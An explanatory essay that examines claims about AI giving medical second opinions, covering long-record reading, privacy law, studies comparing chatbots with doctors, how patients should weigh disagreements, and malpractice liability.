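As an illustration, a thousand-page medical record with 450 words a page would contain 450,000 words. A doctor reading at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute would need 30 hours to finish it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the same record would be roughly 600,000 tokens.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both released in spring 2025, could each accept about a million tokens at once, so the record in this example would have fit in models that are now well over a year old. Consumer apps often allow less text in one conversation than the model can accept, so the model may receive only the pages the app selects.

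Kennedy's figure of six minutes is too low for a typical visit. Neprash and colleagues (2023) used time stamps in electronic records to measure more than eight million US primary care visits, and found an average of 18.9 minutes, about three times his figure. Some visits are certainly as short as he said. But even a doctor who spent all 19 minutes reading would get through only ten or eleven pages at the same speed.

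The comparison is still a bit unfair to doctors, because many have known the patient for years and some read up before the appointment. Much of the thousand pages will also be repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined more than 100 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier notes. Duplication means there is less to read, but an allergy recorded in error can appear forty times and look well established.

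Doctors can use the same software. In 2025 Stanford's hospitals began testing ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. A doctor with the AI's summary on screen is a stronger competitor than the rushed doctor Kennedy described.

### Would it notice page 740?

A model can accept a whole record and still miss something in it. Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding a fact in a text and asking a question that shared hardly any words with that fact. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly when the text was short, but 70% when it was 32,000 tokens long, which is only about 53 pages in the example above.

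Medical records are full of such facts. A patient asks why she is always tired, and page 740 has the line "ferritin 9," without the word "tired." Connecting the two requires knowing that ferritin reflects the body's iron stores, that 9 is low, and that a lack of iron causes fatigue. Any current model can state all three facts if asked. Applying them to one line out of tens of thousands is harder, as is picking that page at all if the software searches the record first.

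*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) used real notes from 100 hospital stays to compare summaries written by a model with those written by physicians. Doctors who weren't told which were which rated the two kinds about equally good overall. Counting omissions, the model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors each, and the physicians' averaged 1.8.

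This is decent support for Kennedy, but the stays lasted only three to six days, so the notes were far shorter than a thousand pages. The models in both studies are old by late 2026 standards, though, and their successors very probably do better. I would treat the error rates as out of date but still watch for the same types of error.

A patient can guard against some of them by asking the chatbot for the date and source of each important fact, then opening that page.

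### What happens to privacy

Whether HIPAA protects a medical record depends on who holds it. The law binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, and the "business associates" that handle data for them. Once a patient has a record sent to an app made by anyone else, the information is "no longer subject to the protections" of the HIPAA rules, according to HHS's *FAQs* (2019). Oscar is an insurer, so HIPAA should cover the records it holds in its own app, but it generally doesn't cover a copy that the patient loads into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account.

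Jennifer Oliva, a health law scholar, wrote in Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records* (2026) that HIPAA is narrower than its reputation suggests. CMS asks the apps it promotes to follow HIPAA only if they come from an organisation that HIPAA already covers. Other apps go through a CMS review, in which they disclose their data sources and terms and complete what CMS calls "a basic security checklist."

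Other laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 it accused GoodRx, a discount drug service, of sharing users' health information with advertisers, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. An FTC rule also requires many health apps to tell users about a breach, which includes sharing their data without permission. Some states go further, such as Washington, which requires companies to get consent before they collect or share much of people's health data and lets residents sue.

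Where HIPAA doesn't apply, a patient's privacy depends heavily on what the company has promised. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said it would store health conversations separately and not use them to train its main models. Anthropic said it doesn't train on the health data users connect to Claude. These commitments are useful, but a court can override a company's plans for its data. For several months in 2025, a federal judge made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

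Apps can also seek outside accreditation under a privacy code called the CARIN Code. Wickenhauser (2026), in *What CMS’s Medicare App Library Means for Patient Access, Transparency, and Trust*, argues that this makes them more accountable. Her employer, DirectTrust, does the accrediting, so she has an interest in that conclusion, but the FTC can enforce an app's public commitment to follow the code.

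HIPAA doesn't guarantee that records stay private either. Defend Public Health warns that AI models have "already breached and published private health data," and links to a report about 483,000 patients of a New York health system. In that case, a hospital vendor had left a database exposed on the internet. This was an ordinary security failure, and HIPAA covers such vendors.

Older patients seem wary of letting AI use their medical records. In a KFF survey, only 31% of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to access their records and give them personal advice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption*. About eight in ten had used a health app or website in the past year, so a dislike of technology doesn't fully explain the distrust.

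### The surveillance objection

Some of the sharpest suspicion comes from the right. Kyrylenko subtitled her article on the speech "RFK Jr.'s Algorithmic Medical State." The fear behind such a phrase is that a system that can find all of a patient's records for the patient can also find them for someone else. Scattered records are a nuisance, but they make it hard for an official to look up everyone who has had an abortion, a psychiatric diagnosis or a particular vaccine.

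CMS's own framework gives this fear some basis. Insurers, "including CMS," can query the network for clinical data about a visit if they received a claim for it in the past 60 days. This power is limited and has an obvious use, since insurers want to confirm that the treatment they are paying for took place. Each query must include its purpose, and the network must log who looked at a patient's data, when and why, which helps the patient discover misuse, but only after it has happened.

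Kennedy's other plans make the objection stronger. Seitz (2026), in *RFK Jr. Pursues Federal Government Access to Americans’ Medical Records*, reported that he is seeking federal access to medical records for a project on autism and vaccine injuries, and that a Nebraska nonprofit that has received millions of federal dollars is cooperating with the project. HHS has already given Medicaid recipients' data to immigration enforcement, which shows that data collected for one purpose can be used for another.

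HHS answers that patients are the ones gaining control, as its spokeswoman argued after the speech. Amy Gleason, now chief product officer of a new technology office at CMS, told Seitz and colleagues that the ecosystem is "an open, voluntary technical collaboration" meant to give people more access to their health information. That fairly describes one half of the system. Patients decide whether to fetch their records and which app to give them to, and the framework doesn't give the government the copy on a patient's phone.

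But a patient who controls that copy doesn't control the others. Even if she never uses a chatbot, her hospital still has her records, and its network may answer queries about her from doctors and insurers. Companies also have access to officials. Seitz and colleagues found that officials had used a private Slack chat room to invite firms including OpenAI and Anthropic to an FDA listening session on health chatbots in February. At least 35 industry organisations attended, and the meeting never appeared on the agency's public calendar. Patients weren't invited, which makes it harder to believe that they have control.

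## Is AI better informed than any doctor, and does that help a patient?

No doctor has read as much medicine as a current AI model has processed, and in most published comparisons AI has beaten doctors at diagnosing cases that somebody else had written up. This is good evidence for Kennedy's claim. But when researchers gave ordinary people in Britain medical scenarios, those who used a chatbot to work out what was wrong did no better than those who used a search engine or their own judgment.

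A doctor or a chatbot can be informed about medicine, about the patient's record, or about how the patient looks and behaves in person. If a 60-year-old woman is short of breath, medical knowledge includes the dozens of diseases that could cause it. Her record might show that a blood test two years ago found mild anaemia. Someone in the room with her might see that her ankles are swollen and notice that she hesitates before saying she takes her tablets.

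Kennedy's figure of a thousand pages refers to the patient's medical record. Software can read a record far faster than a doctor can, but it can still miss an important page. Most studies comparing AI with doctors test medical knowledge instead, and give both much the same facts about the patient.

### Cases on paper

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI with doctors. AI scored higher in all eight. These are six of them:

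| Task | AI tested | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six written cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Deciding what to do in five written cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Including the right diagnosis in a list of ten, for 302 published cases | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Giving a second opinion on 76 real emergency cases | o1 | 55.3% | not tested | 67.1% |
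| Diagnosing 311 simulated emergency cases | MIRA | 78.1% | not tested | 87.8% |
| Planning care at a first visit, in 100 scenarios with actors | AMIE | 72% | not tested | 95% |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, because each study had its own tasks and marking scheme.

The emergency second opinions come closest to what Kennedy described. In that study, which Peter Brodeur and others published in *Science* in 2026, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 of 76 patients (67.1%) at triage, when staff first assess a patient. The doctors did so for 42 (55.3%). This is a useful lead, but the model still missed the diagnosis for 25 patients.

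The model also worked only from text. Narang (2026), discussing the study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, cautions that clinical practice involves visual and auditory cues too.

These studies don't quite test the claim about "any doctor in the country," because most of the doctors in them were generalists, such as internists, emergency doctors and family doctors. Beating an internist at a puzzle about a rare kidney disease doesn't show that AI beats a kidney specialist. The same limit applies to MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) covered in October. It diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed simulation and chose tests with lower estimated costs.

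GPT-4 and o1 are several generations behind the models patients can use now, though. Those newer models would very probably score higher on the same cases, which favours Kennedy's claim.

Even AI's knowledge of medicine has two weak spots, one of which is new guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested whether models keep up when medical advice changes. In a sample of 300 answers, an automated judge found that 91.3% showed some recognition of the revised advice, but only 57.3% applied it fully. Clinicians who marked the same answers put full application at 52.0%. A chatbot might, for instance, mention that a guideline has changed and then recommend the old dose. Doctors also miss new guidance, and these figures don't show who misses more.

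The other is the early stage of an illness. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a test of several versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. With limited early information, the models tended to settle on a diagnosis too soon and got it wrong 80% of the time. They did well once the information was nearly complete. People seeking a second opinion usually have some test results already, so they are better placed than someone asking a chatbot about a pain that started that morning.

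### MIRA and AMIE

Two papers in *Nature* in June 2026 covered more than diagnosis puzzles, and they are the strongest recent evidence that AI can handle a case from beginning to end. The cardiologist and writer Eric Topol discussed both.

MIRA, built by academic researchers in Germany, works inside a copy of a hospital's record system. According to Nature Asia, it can choose from more than 85,000 options as it orders tests, interprets the results, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions. In a head-to-head comparison with ten physicians, it averaged 87.8% accuracy in diagnosis, against 78.1% for the physicians. That comparison used 311 cases, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, although news reports often give the number as "500 cases." The researchers used 574 cases in all, covering eight diagnoses.

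MIRA's patients were simulated. A second AI system played each one and answered MIRA's questions using text from the real patient's discharge summary. Doctors write that summary at the end of a hospital stay, when they generally know what was wrong, so it may leave out most of the misleading details. A real patient with appendicitis, for example, may spend the first five minutes talking about a curry she ate. MIRA also requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures, though the doctors requested even fewer, at 38.3%.

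AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's medical chatbot. In the *Nature* study, AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each looked after patients, played by actors, over three visits. Examiners judged 95% of AMIE's plans and 72% of the doctors' plans appropriate overall at the first visit. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%, according to scienceaccountability (2026), in *Science Notes*, a digest of Topol's article.

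The Google team also wrote 600 questions about medicines. Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that AMIE scored 58% on the harder ones and the doctors scored 48%, even though the doctors could look things up. So AMIE was better informed about drugs than those doctors, but it still got about four in ten of the harder questions wrong.

The doctors in the AMIE study had to consult by typing in a chat window, which isn't how they normally work, and they couldn't see or hear the patient. Some of AMIE's lead may come from this format, which suits a chatbot. The Next Web reported that the experts behind both systems say neither is ready for real medicine.

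### Emanuel's paper, and the objection to it

Ezekiel Emanuel, who said Kennedy doesn't understand how AI works, has made a bolder case for medical AI than Kennedy. His essay "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" appeared in *JAMA* in mid-August (epocrates, a medical reference service, gives August 17, but Littrell says September). He wrote it with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Emanuel's university.

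The paper concludes that for five kinds of cognitive task in medicine, AI working alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care." This is a forecast based on a review of other researchers' studies, not a new trial, and the paper describes it as one that is "unsettling but seems probable." It predicts that AI will be ready to handle some of this work by itself by 2030.

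Emanuel claims that a doctor working with AI can do worse than AI alone, contrary to what most people assume. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, he reasoned that if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it will mostly be changing right answers. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 cases and makes one mistake, and the doctor overrules it 20 times. Even if the doctor catches that mistake, the other 19 changes make a right answer wrong, so the pair is right 981 times, compared with 999 for the AI alone.

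The table above gives this argument mixed support. AI alone did clearly better at diagnosis than doctors who had its help (92% against 76% in one study and 59.1% against 51.7% in another), but the two were practically level on deciding what to do next. No AI in the table came close to 99.9%.

The paper supports Kennedy on who is better informed. But a patient who takes an AI second opinion to a doctor and lets the doctor decide is getting hybrid care, which Emanuel and his co-authors expect to be worse than leaving the doctor out.

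John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected in *Wired* that some of the studies in the paper were simulations rather than blinded experiments. According to Littrell, he added that his organisation sees potential in these tools only within a care plan that a physician governs. Whyte is right that some of the studies were simulations, but simulations can also be blinded. In an earlier AMIE study, patient actors held text consultations under double-blind conditions, and AMIE's top diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors. Simulations can't measure whether patients get better or worse, because nobody in them is ill.

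Topol made that point more directly, writing on X that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven." In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji reached a similar conclusion from the history of attempts to improve hospital care. He cites Donabedian's triad, a standard framework that judges care by its structure, process and outcomes. Nearly all the studies above measure process, meaning whether the diagnosis or plan was right. Good process often leads to good outcomes, but not reliably, which is why researchers test drugs on patients even after learning how they act in the body.

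Emanuel concedes most of this. "Only a few of these studies have been done in real-life clinical situations," he told Southwick, and he said a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment was holding up the rest. That complaint is fair, since a hospital has little reason to run a trial of an AI doctor it couldn't legally employ or bill for, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. Whyte speaks for the people whose work AI will do, according to the paper. He told Owens, "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but Kennedy recommended AI only for second opinions.

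### A chatbot in a real clinic

Google has also tested AMIE on real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited patients who had booked urgent appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before seeing the doctor, and AMIE ended by suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss. Eight weeks later, three physicians read each patient's chart to establish what had been wrong.

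AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who completed both parts. The final diagnosis was among the top three for 75% of patients and in first place for 56%, so a patient who reads only the first item on such a list will often be misled.

Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses about equally good. They also found no significant difference in the safety of the plans, though 98 patients is too few to detect a small difference. The doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money.

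The reason is probably that the doctors knew more about the patients, though not more about medicine. AMIE had no access to the patient's record, couldn't examine anyone and couldn't hear a tone of voice. It therefore had to keep more possibilities open, which meant suggesting more tests. If a man has a cough, a doctor who has listened to his chest and seen last month's X-ray may not need another X-ray, but a chatbot that has done neither could sensibly suggest one.

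The comparison also favored the doctors, because the clinic sent them AMIE's conversation with the patient beforehand. About a quarter of those who answered a survey hadn't had a chance to read it. Those who had read it called it helpful in 75% of their surveys. In interviews, doctors said patients arrived with a clearer story and the visit could move on to deciding what to do. Kennedy's department described a similar future after the speech.

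In October, Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) that *The Lancet* had published the study. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and people whose main problem was their mental health. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

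AMIE grew more confident as each conversation went on, whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis, and its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues note that research on physicians has found the same thing.

A chatbot's inability to examine patients matters less for diagnosis than one might think. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. In that study, however, a trained doctor chose which questions to ask the patients.

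### When patients do the asking

The best-known test of what happens without a trained questioner was led from Oxford. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios written by doctors. One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, another about a new mother who was exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what the condition might be and where to seek help. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

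The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56% of cases, compared with 44% for the people using them, according to Lin in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

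The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek help. They were worse at naming the condition, as Rebecca Payne, a family doctor on the research team, wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three things that went wrong. People often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small changes of wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. Payne adds that the chatbots frequently mentioned the right condition, but the participant didn't notice it or had forgotten it by the end of the conversation.

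This last problem would remain even if the model's medical knowledge improved greatly. If a chatbot lists six possible causes and the right one is fourth, the patient has technically received the correct diagnosis, but it hasn't helped her much.

There are two reasons not to apply the 34% directly to patients today. The participants weren't ill, and someone reading about a stranger's headache may type two lines and give up, while a person with the headache will keep going and can answer a follow-up question about it. On the other hand, the participants had all the relevant facts in front of them, and real patients have to work out which facts are relevant.

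The models were also old. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* names GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3, all from 2024. Payne responds that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain, and some evidence supports this.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a 2026 product, ChatGPT Health, with 60 clinician-written cases, varying the circumstances of each to produce 960 responses. The product did well with moderately urgent problems and badly with the least and most urgent ones. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that it recommended seeking care in 64.8% of cases where the patient could have stayed at home, and rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, it recommended an evaluation in 24 to 48 hours.

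In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation rose almost twelvefold if a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, and the changes were mostly towards less urgent care. The margin of error is wide (about four to 37 times), but the direction is clear enough. Lin also says the product showed its crisis messages less reliably to suicidal users who had named a method than to those who hadn't.

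ChatGPT Health made dangerous mistakes about urgency even though clinicians wrote the cases and the input was good. This complicates the usual explanation of the Oxford trial, that AI can give the right answer but people ask badly. Deciding how soon somebody needs help is a different skill from naming a disease.

The best counter-evidence also comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. They were randomly assigned to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user first, and their diagnoses were 27.6% more accurate on average, so a good part of the problem seems to be who asks the questions. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already dated.

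Breda and colleagues then showed 517 of the conversations to clinicians, who wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other clinicians marked all the lists without knowing who had written them, and the AI's lists were significantly more accurate (odds ratio 2.56). But the clinicians who wrote lists had to work from conversations the AI had conducted and couldn't ask their own questions. The diagnoses counted as correct were those that participants said a health professional had given them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one.

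Two randomised trials have measured the effects of AI during real care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some of the 2,069 patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the rest did not. The chatbot took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. It shortened consultations by 28.7%, from an average of 4.4 minutes to 3.1, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. Even without the chatbot, the visits were shorter than Kennedy's six minutes. Whether patients would want them shorter still depends on what happened to the lost time.

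The other trial gave the AI to clinicians and is one of the few that tracked how patients did. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and for 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect. They concluded that the help was safe and that any benefit is "probably modest." Few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement.

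There still seems to be no randomised trial in which real patients put their own questions to the models of late 2026. The 34% from the Oxford trial is probably too low for those models, particularly for a patient who answers follow-up questions, but nobody has measured by how much. A study of how people use conversational health AI has just begun. Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reported on November 15 that Apple plans to recruit 200,000 Americans for it, with technology from the start-up OpenEvidence. The study should reveal a lot about what people ask, but it may reveal less about whether the answers were right.

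### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A second opinion changes something only when it differs from the first. Suppose that, in a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a doctor gives the right diagnosis in 85 and an AI system in 90. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a case the doctor gets wrong is no harder than usual for the AI. The AI would then be right in 90% of the 15 cases the doctor gets wrong, or 13.5 cases, and the doctor would be right in 85% of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, or 8.5 cases.

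Now suppose the patient leaves out half the story, and the AI's score falls to 34, as in the Oxford trial.

| Out of 100 cases | AI right in 90 | AI right in 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5 | 28.9 |
| Only the AI right | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Only the doctor right | 8.5 | 56.1 |
| Both wrong | 1.5 | 9.9 |

When exactly one of the AI and the doctor is right, it is the AI about three times in five with good input, but only one time in twelve with poor input. The model is the same in both cases, and its answers look equally fluent and confident to the patient. So "AI is more accurate than doctors" can be true in a study and still be terrible advice for a particular person deciding whom to believe.

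The table also shows why simply following the AI instead of the doctor is the wrong use of a second opinion. In the first column, a patient who always follows the doctor gets the right diagnosis 85 times, and one who always follows the AI gets it 90 times. A patient who could settle each disagreement correctly, perhaps with another test, would get it 98.5 times, so most of the benefit comes from finding out who is right. Even in the second column, settling every disagreement would raise the total from 85 to 90.1, though it would mean following up a great many false leads.

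In practice, an AI and a doctor tend to make the same errors more often than chance would predict, especially when the AI has read the doctor's notes. If they shared more of their errors, both might be right in 82 of 100 cases, only the AI in 8 and only the doctor in 3. Disagreements would be rarer, and each one would favour the AI more strongly. But both would be wrong in 7 cases, up from 1.5, and in some of those they would agree on the same wrong answer.

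Emanuel's argument against hybrids also fits this arithmetic. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. Checking would then hardly be worth the time, though it plainly is when the AI is right 90% of the time.

When a doctor and a chatbot disagree, the patient should first find out whether they were working from the same facts, because the disagreement often disappears once both have the same information. Suppose a man has a sore calf. His doctor says he has strained a muscle, and a chatbot says it could be a blood clot. He may have told the chatbot, but not the doctor, about a ten-hour flight last week. Or the doctor may have felt the leg and found a tender spot exactly where the man had twisted it, which is information the chatbot didn't have.

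A patient can improve a chatbot's answers by asking it to interview him before it offers any diagnosis, since the Fitbit study found that interviews helped. He should then read the whole list of possible diagnoses and ask what finding or test would distinguish the most likely ones. He shouldn't give much weight to how sure the chatbot sounds.

Then he should go back to the doctor with a specific question. "Could this be a clot, given the flight, and would an ultrasound rule it out?" is much easier to answer than "ChatGPT says you're wrong." A good doctor will either order the scan or explain why it isn't needed. If the explanation doesn't make sense to him, or if the decision is a big one, such as surgery or chemotherapy, he has good reason to see another doctor. In the meantime, he shouldn't stop or change a prescribed treatment because of what the chatbot said.

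Urgent cases need a different rule, because waiting for a test can cause harm. If his doctor tells him to go to hospital and the chatbot says it can wait until Thursday, he should go, because ChatGPT Health underrated many emergencies. If the chatbot says it's urgent and the doctor doesn't, the chatbot will often be wrong, but a clot can travel to the lungs, so he should ring the doctor's office that day. If he becomes short of breath, he should call an ambulance straight away.

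## Is it malpractice for a doctor not to consult AI?

A doctor who doesn't consult AI is almost certainly not committing malpractice in any American state in 2026. A patient who sued on that ground would normally need another doctor to testify that competent doctors now consult AI before they diagnose or prescribe, and most competent doctors don't. The malpractice claim is more plausible as a prediction, because the standard of care can change, and the head of a large malpractice insurer expects AI to change it.

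### What OpenAI's people have said

Littrell reported that OpenAI's Felipe Millon told the summit it is malpractice "not to get a second opinion from AI today." Only a professional can commit malpractice, so he must have meant doctors, and "today" makes this a claim about current law.

Sam Altman doesn't seem to have confirmed, corrected or repeated the similar remark that Kennedy attributed to him. His closest statement on record is more than a year older, from a conference on bank regulation. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman calls ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world." He then says he doesn't want to "entrust my medical fate to ChatGPT with no human doctor in the loop." Both remarks are consistent with wanting doctors to check ChatGPT before prescribing, so Kennedy's story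 is plausible. But Altman didn't mention malpractice at the conference, and he could think it wise for doctors to consult AI without thinking that a court would punish them for not doing so.

Others at the company have made more modest claims. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, said on OpenAI's podcast that the product ends up "democratizing the ability to get a second opinion," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says AI will not displace doctors*. That describes an opportunity for patients and doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to use AI.

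Seven weeks before the summit, MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis, or treatment." The article was about a lawsuit by Scott Winters. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported that the suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Winters's lawyer said ChatGPT would be guilty of malpractice if it were a physician.

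Pusateri and Millon don't strictly contradict each other, since a doctor could be obliged to check a tool that doesn't replace anyone. Still, a doctor accused of malpractice for ignoring ChatGPT would want to cite Pusateri's sentence in their defense.

### What the patient has to prove

A malpractice plaintiff has to prove four things, each more likely than not:

1. **Duty.** The doctor had taken on the plaintiff as a patient.
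2. **Breach.** The doctor's care fell below the standard of care.
3. **Causation.** The patient would probably have avoided the injury if the doctor had met the standard.
4. **Harm.** The patient suffered an actual injury, beyond the mistake itself.

The second is where the argument about AI belongs. Jurors don't know how a competent cardiologist reads a heart tracing, so the plaintiff normally has to call an expert, usually a doctor in the same field, to say what competent doctors do and how the defendant fell short. The defendant calls experts too. (Courts make an exception for blunders that anyone can recognise, such as a sponge left inside a patient.)

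State courts and legislatures set the rules for malpractice, which vary by state. Some states compare a doctor with colleagues nationwide, others with doctors in similar communities. A legislature could require doctors to consult AI, but a 2025 Texas law only permits them to use it to help with diagnosis, provided they review what it produces and tell the patient they are using it.

Federal payment rules don't settle the question either. Congress provided in 2015 that guidelines and standards issued under Medicare, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act do not by themselves establish the standard of care in a malpractice case. So if CMS began paying clinics extra to check every diagnosis with an AI system, a clinic that declined would forgo the extra payment, but a patient's lawyer couldn't treat the payment rule as proof of negligence.

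### The doctor who didn't ask

Suppose a man tells his family doctor that he is exhausted, dizzy and losing weight. The doctor blames overwork. Three weeks later the man collapses and is left with brain damage. The cause is Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands stop making essential hormones. His lawyer gives the doctor's notes to a chatbot, which lists Addison's disease second among the possible diagnoses.

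Duty and harm are easy to prove here, but it is very hard to prove that the doctor breached that duty by failing to consult AI. Only 17% of the American doctors in an AMA survey used AI to assist with diagnosis, so an expert could hardly testify that all competent family doctors do. The lawyer might point to OpenAI's *Keeping patients first*, which repeats the survey's finding that more than four in five doctors use AI, but that figure includes doctors who use it for any purpose.

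Causation is also difficult to prove. The lawyer's chatbot answered after everyone knew the diagnosis, and a newer model may have replaced the one available on the day of the visit. Even with the right model, answers vary. If it named Addison's disease in 14 runs out of 20, the patient could say that the doctor would probably have seen the warning. But he would also have to show that the doctor would have acted on it. If the chance of that was 60%, the chance of both is 42%, below the "more likely than not" standard. Juries don't usually multiply probabilities like this, but a good defence lawyer might show them the calculation. Some states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, even if that chance was below 50%.

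The man has a much better case if his lawyer leaves out AI and argues that a competent family doctor would have thought of Addison's disease and ordered a blood test. Patients have won cases of that kind for generations. A duty to consult AI would matter only where a competent doctor could reasonably have missed the disease, and then the patient is asking the court to hold the doctor to a higher standard than the profession's own.

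No published American decision seems to have found a doctor negligent for not consulting a chatbot, and there is little case law on medical AI of any kind. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha reviewed more than 800 software cases, in and outside health care, and found 51 about physical injuries.

A doctor faces more legal risk after rejecting an AI's correct warning than when no AI was used. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had members of the public judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient over the bleed and 65% over the cancer. When an AI system had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, the figures were 73% and 79%.

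Those participants read a short description rather than sitting through a trial, but the result complicates the case for "at least checking AI." A doctor who checks, disagrees and turns out to be wrong has created evidence that a doctor who never checked wouldn't have to explain. If doctors conclude that checking adds to their legal risk, fear of malpractice suits will keep some of them from using AI.

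### The doctor who did as the AI said

Suppose a woman with diabetes has a bone infection in her foot. The guideline her doctor usually follows calls for six weeks of antibiotics. An AI system recommends ten days, and the doctor agrees. The infection returns, and a surgeon removes part of the foot.

This patient's case is far stronger. Her expert can cite the guideline to prove breach, and then needs only to persuade the jury that the full course would probably have saved the foot. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a podcast in February 2026 that if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care and the outcome is bad, "by definition, the doctor has violated the standard of care." Robert Wachter, the San Francisco expert on medical technology, sits on the same insurer's board, which he disclosed when he wrote about a lawsuit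 against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Health*.

"By definition" is slightly too strong. Many states protect a doctor who follows a treatment that a respectable minority of the profession accepts, so if good trials supported the short course and some specialists had adopted it, the doctor could defend the decision on those grounds. The software's recommendation would add little to that defence, particularly since the FDA's exemption for decision support is based on the assumption that a professional can review the reasoning. The doctor might try to shift some of the blame to the developer, but that wouldn't necessarily excuse the doctor.

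Anderson's more important point is that a doctor who departs from the standard of care on AI's advice risks liability if the patient does badly but gets no legal credit if the patient does well, since without an injury there is no lawsuit. He expects this incentive to slow the use of AI in clinics. His company pays when its doctors lose lawsuits, which gives him a reason to prefer caution but also a reason to understand the legal risks.

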